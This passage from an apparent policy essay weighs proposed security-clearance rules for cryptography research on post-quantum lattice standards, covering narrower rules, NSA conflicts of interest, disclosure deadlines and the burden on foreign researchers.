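The lost months would also slow defensive work. Cryptographers trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it, so researchers need to attack the new standards too. Anthropic recently published papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of those standards. A broad rule could stop research like this just as everyone on the internet is being told to rely on lattices. Exempting this research would also be risky, because a successful attack on a new standard could be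 even more dangerous than one on an old cipher.

A narrower rule would be easier to defend. The government could require clearances only for people who see a working attack on a widely used algorithm. Uncleared researchers could test new designs until they found something serious, but would then have to report it and stop. The lab would lose much less time, though the rule would depend on researchers recognizing a dangerous result early.

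Soghoian also worries about the NSA itself, which both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. He said you never know which side is making the decisions. In this case the defensive side seems to have made them. According to VandeHei, the agency issued its public warning sooner than even the companies expected. But if the NSA saw every new finding first, and everyone who understood it had signed a lifelong secrecy agreement, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the agency was keeping a weakness for its own use. A fixed deadline for warning the public, with exceptions approved by someone outside the NSA, would reduce that risk.

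The rule would be hardest on researchers from other countries. One of Reuters' sources said the government could classify some non-American cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to look at it. The companies would have to seek exemptions for them or give the research to American staff. A limited access authorization probably wouldn't cover the work.

This is unfair, and it is also a security problem. A cryptographer who has lost access to a finding still remembers it. Chinese researchers in the United States already have reasons to leave. Several told the Carnegie Endowment (2025) that customs officials had confiscated and searched their devices, or those of friends and colleagues. A researcher who also loses their project may take a job abroad and be able to reconstruct the result there, perhaps without copying any files. The government would do better to let the people who made a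 discovery keep working on it under close supervision, even if everyone who joins later needs a clearance.
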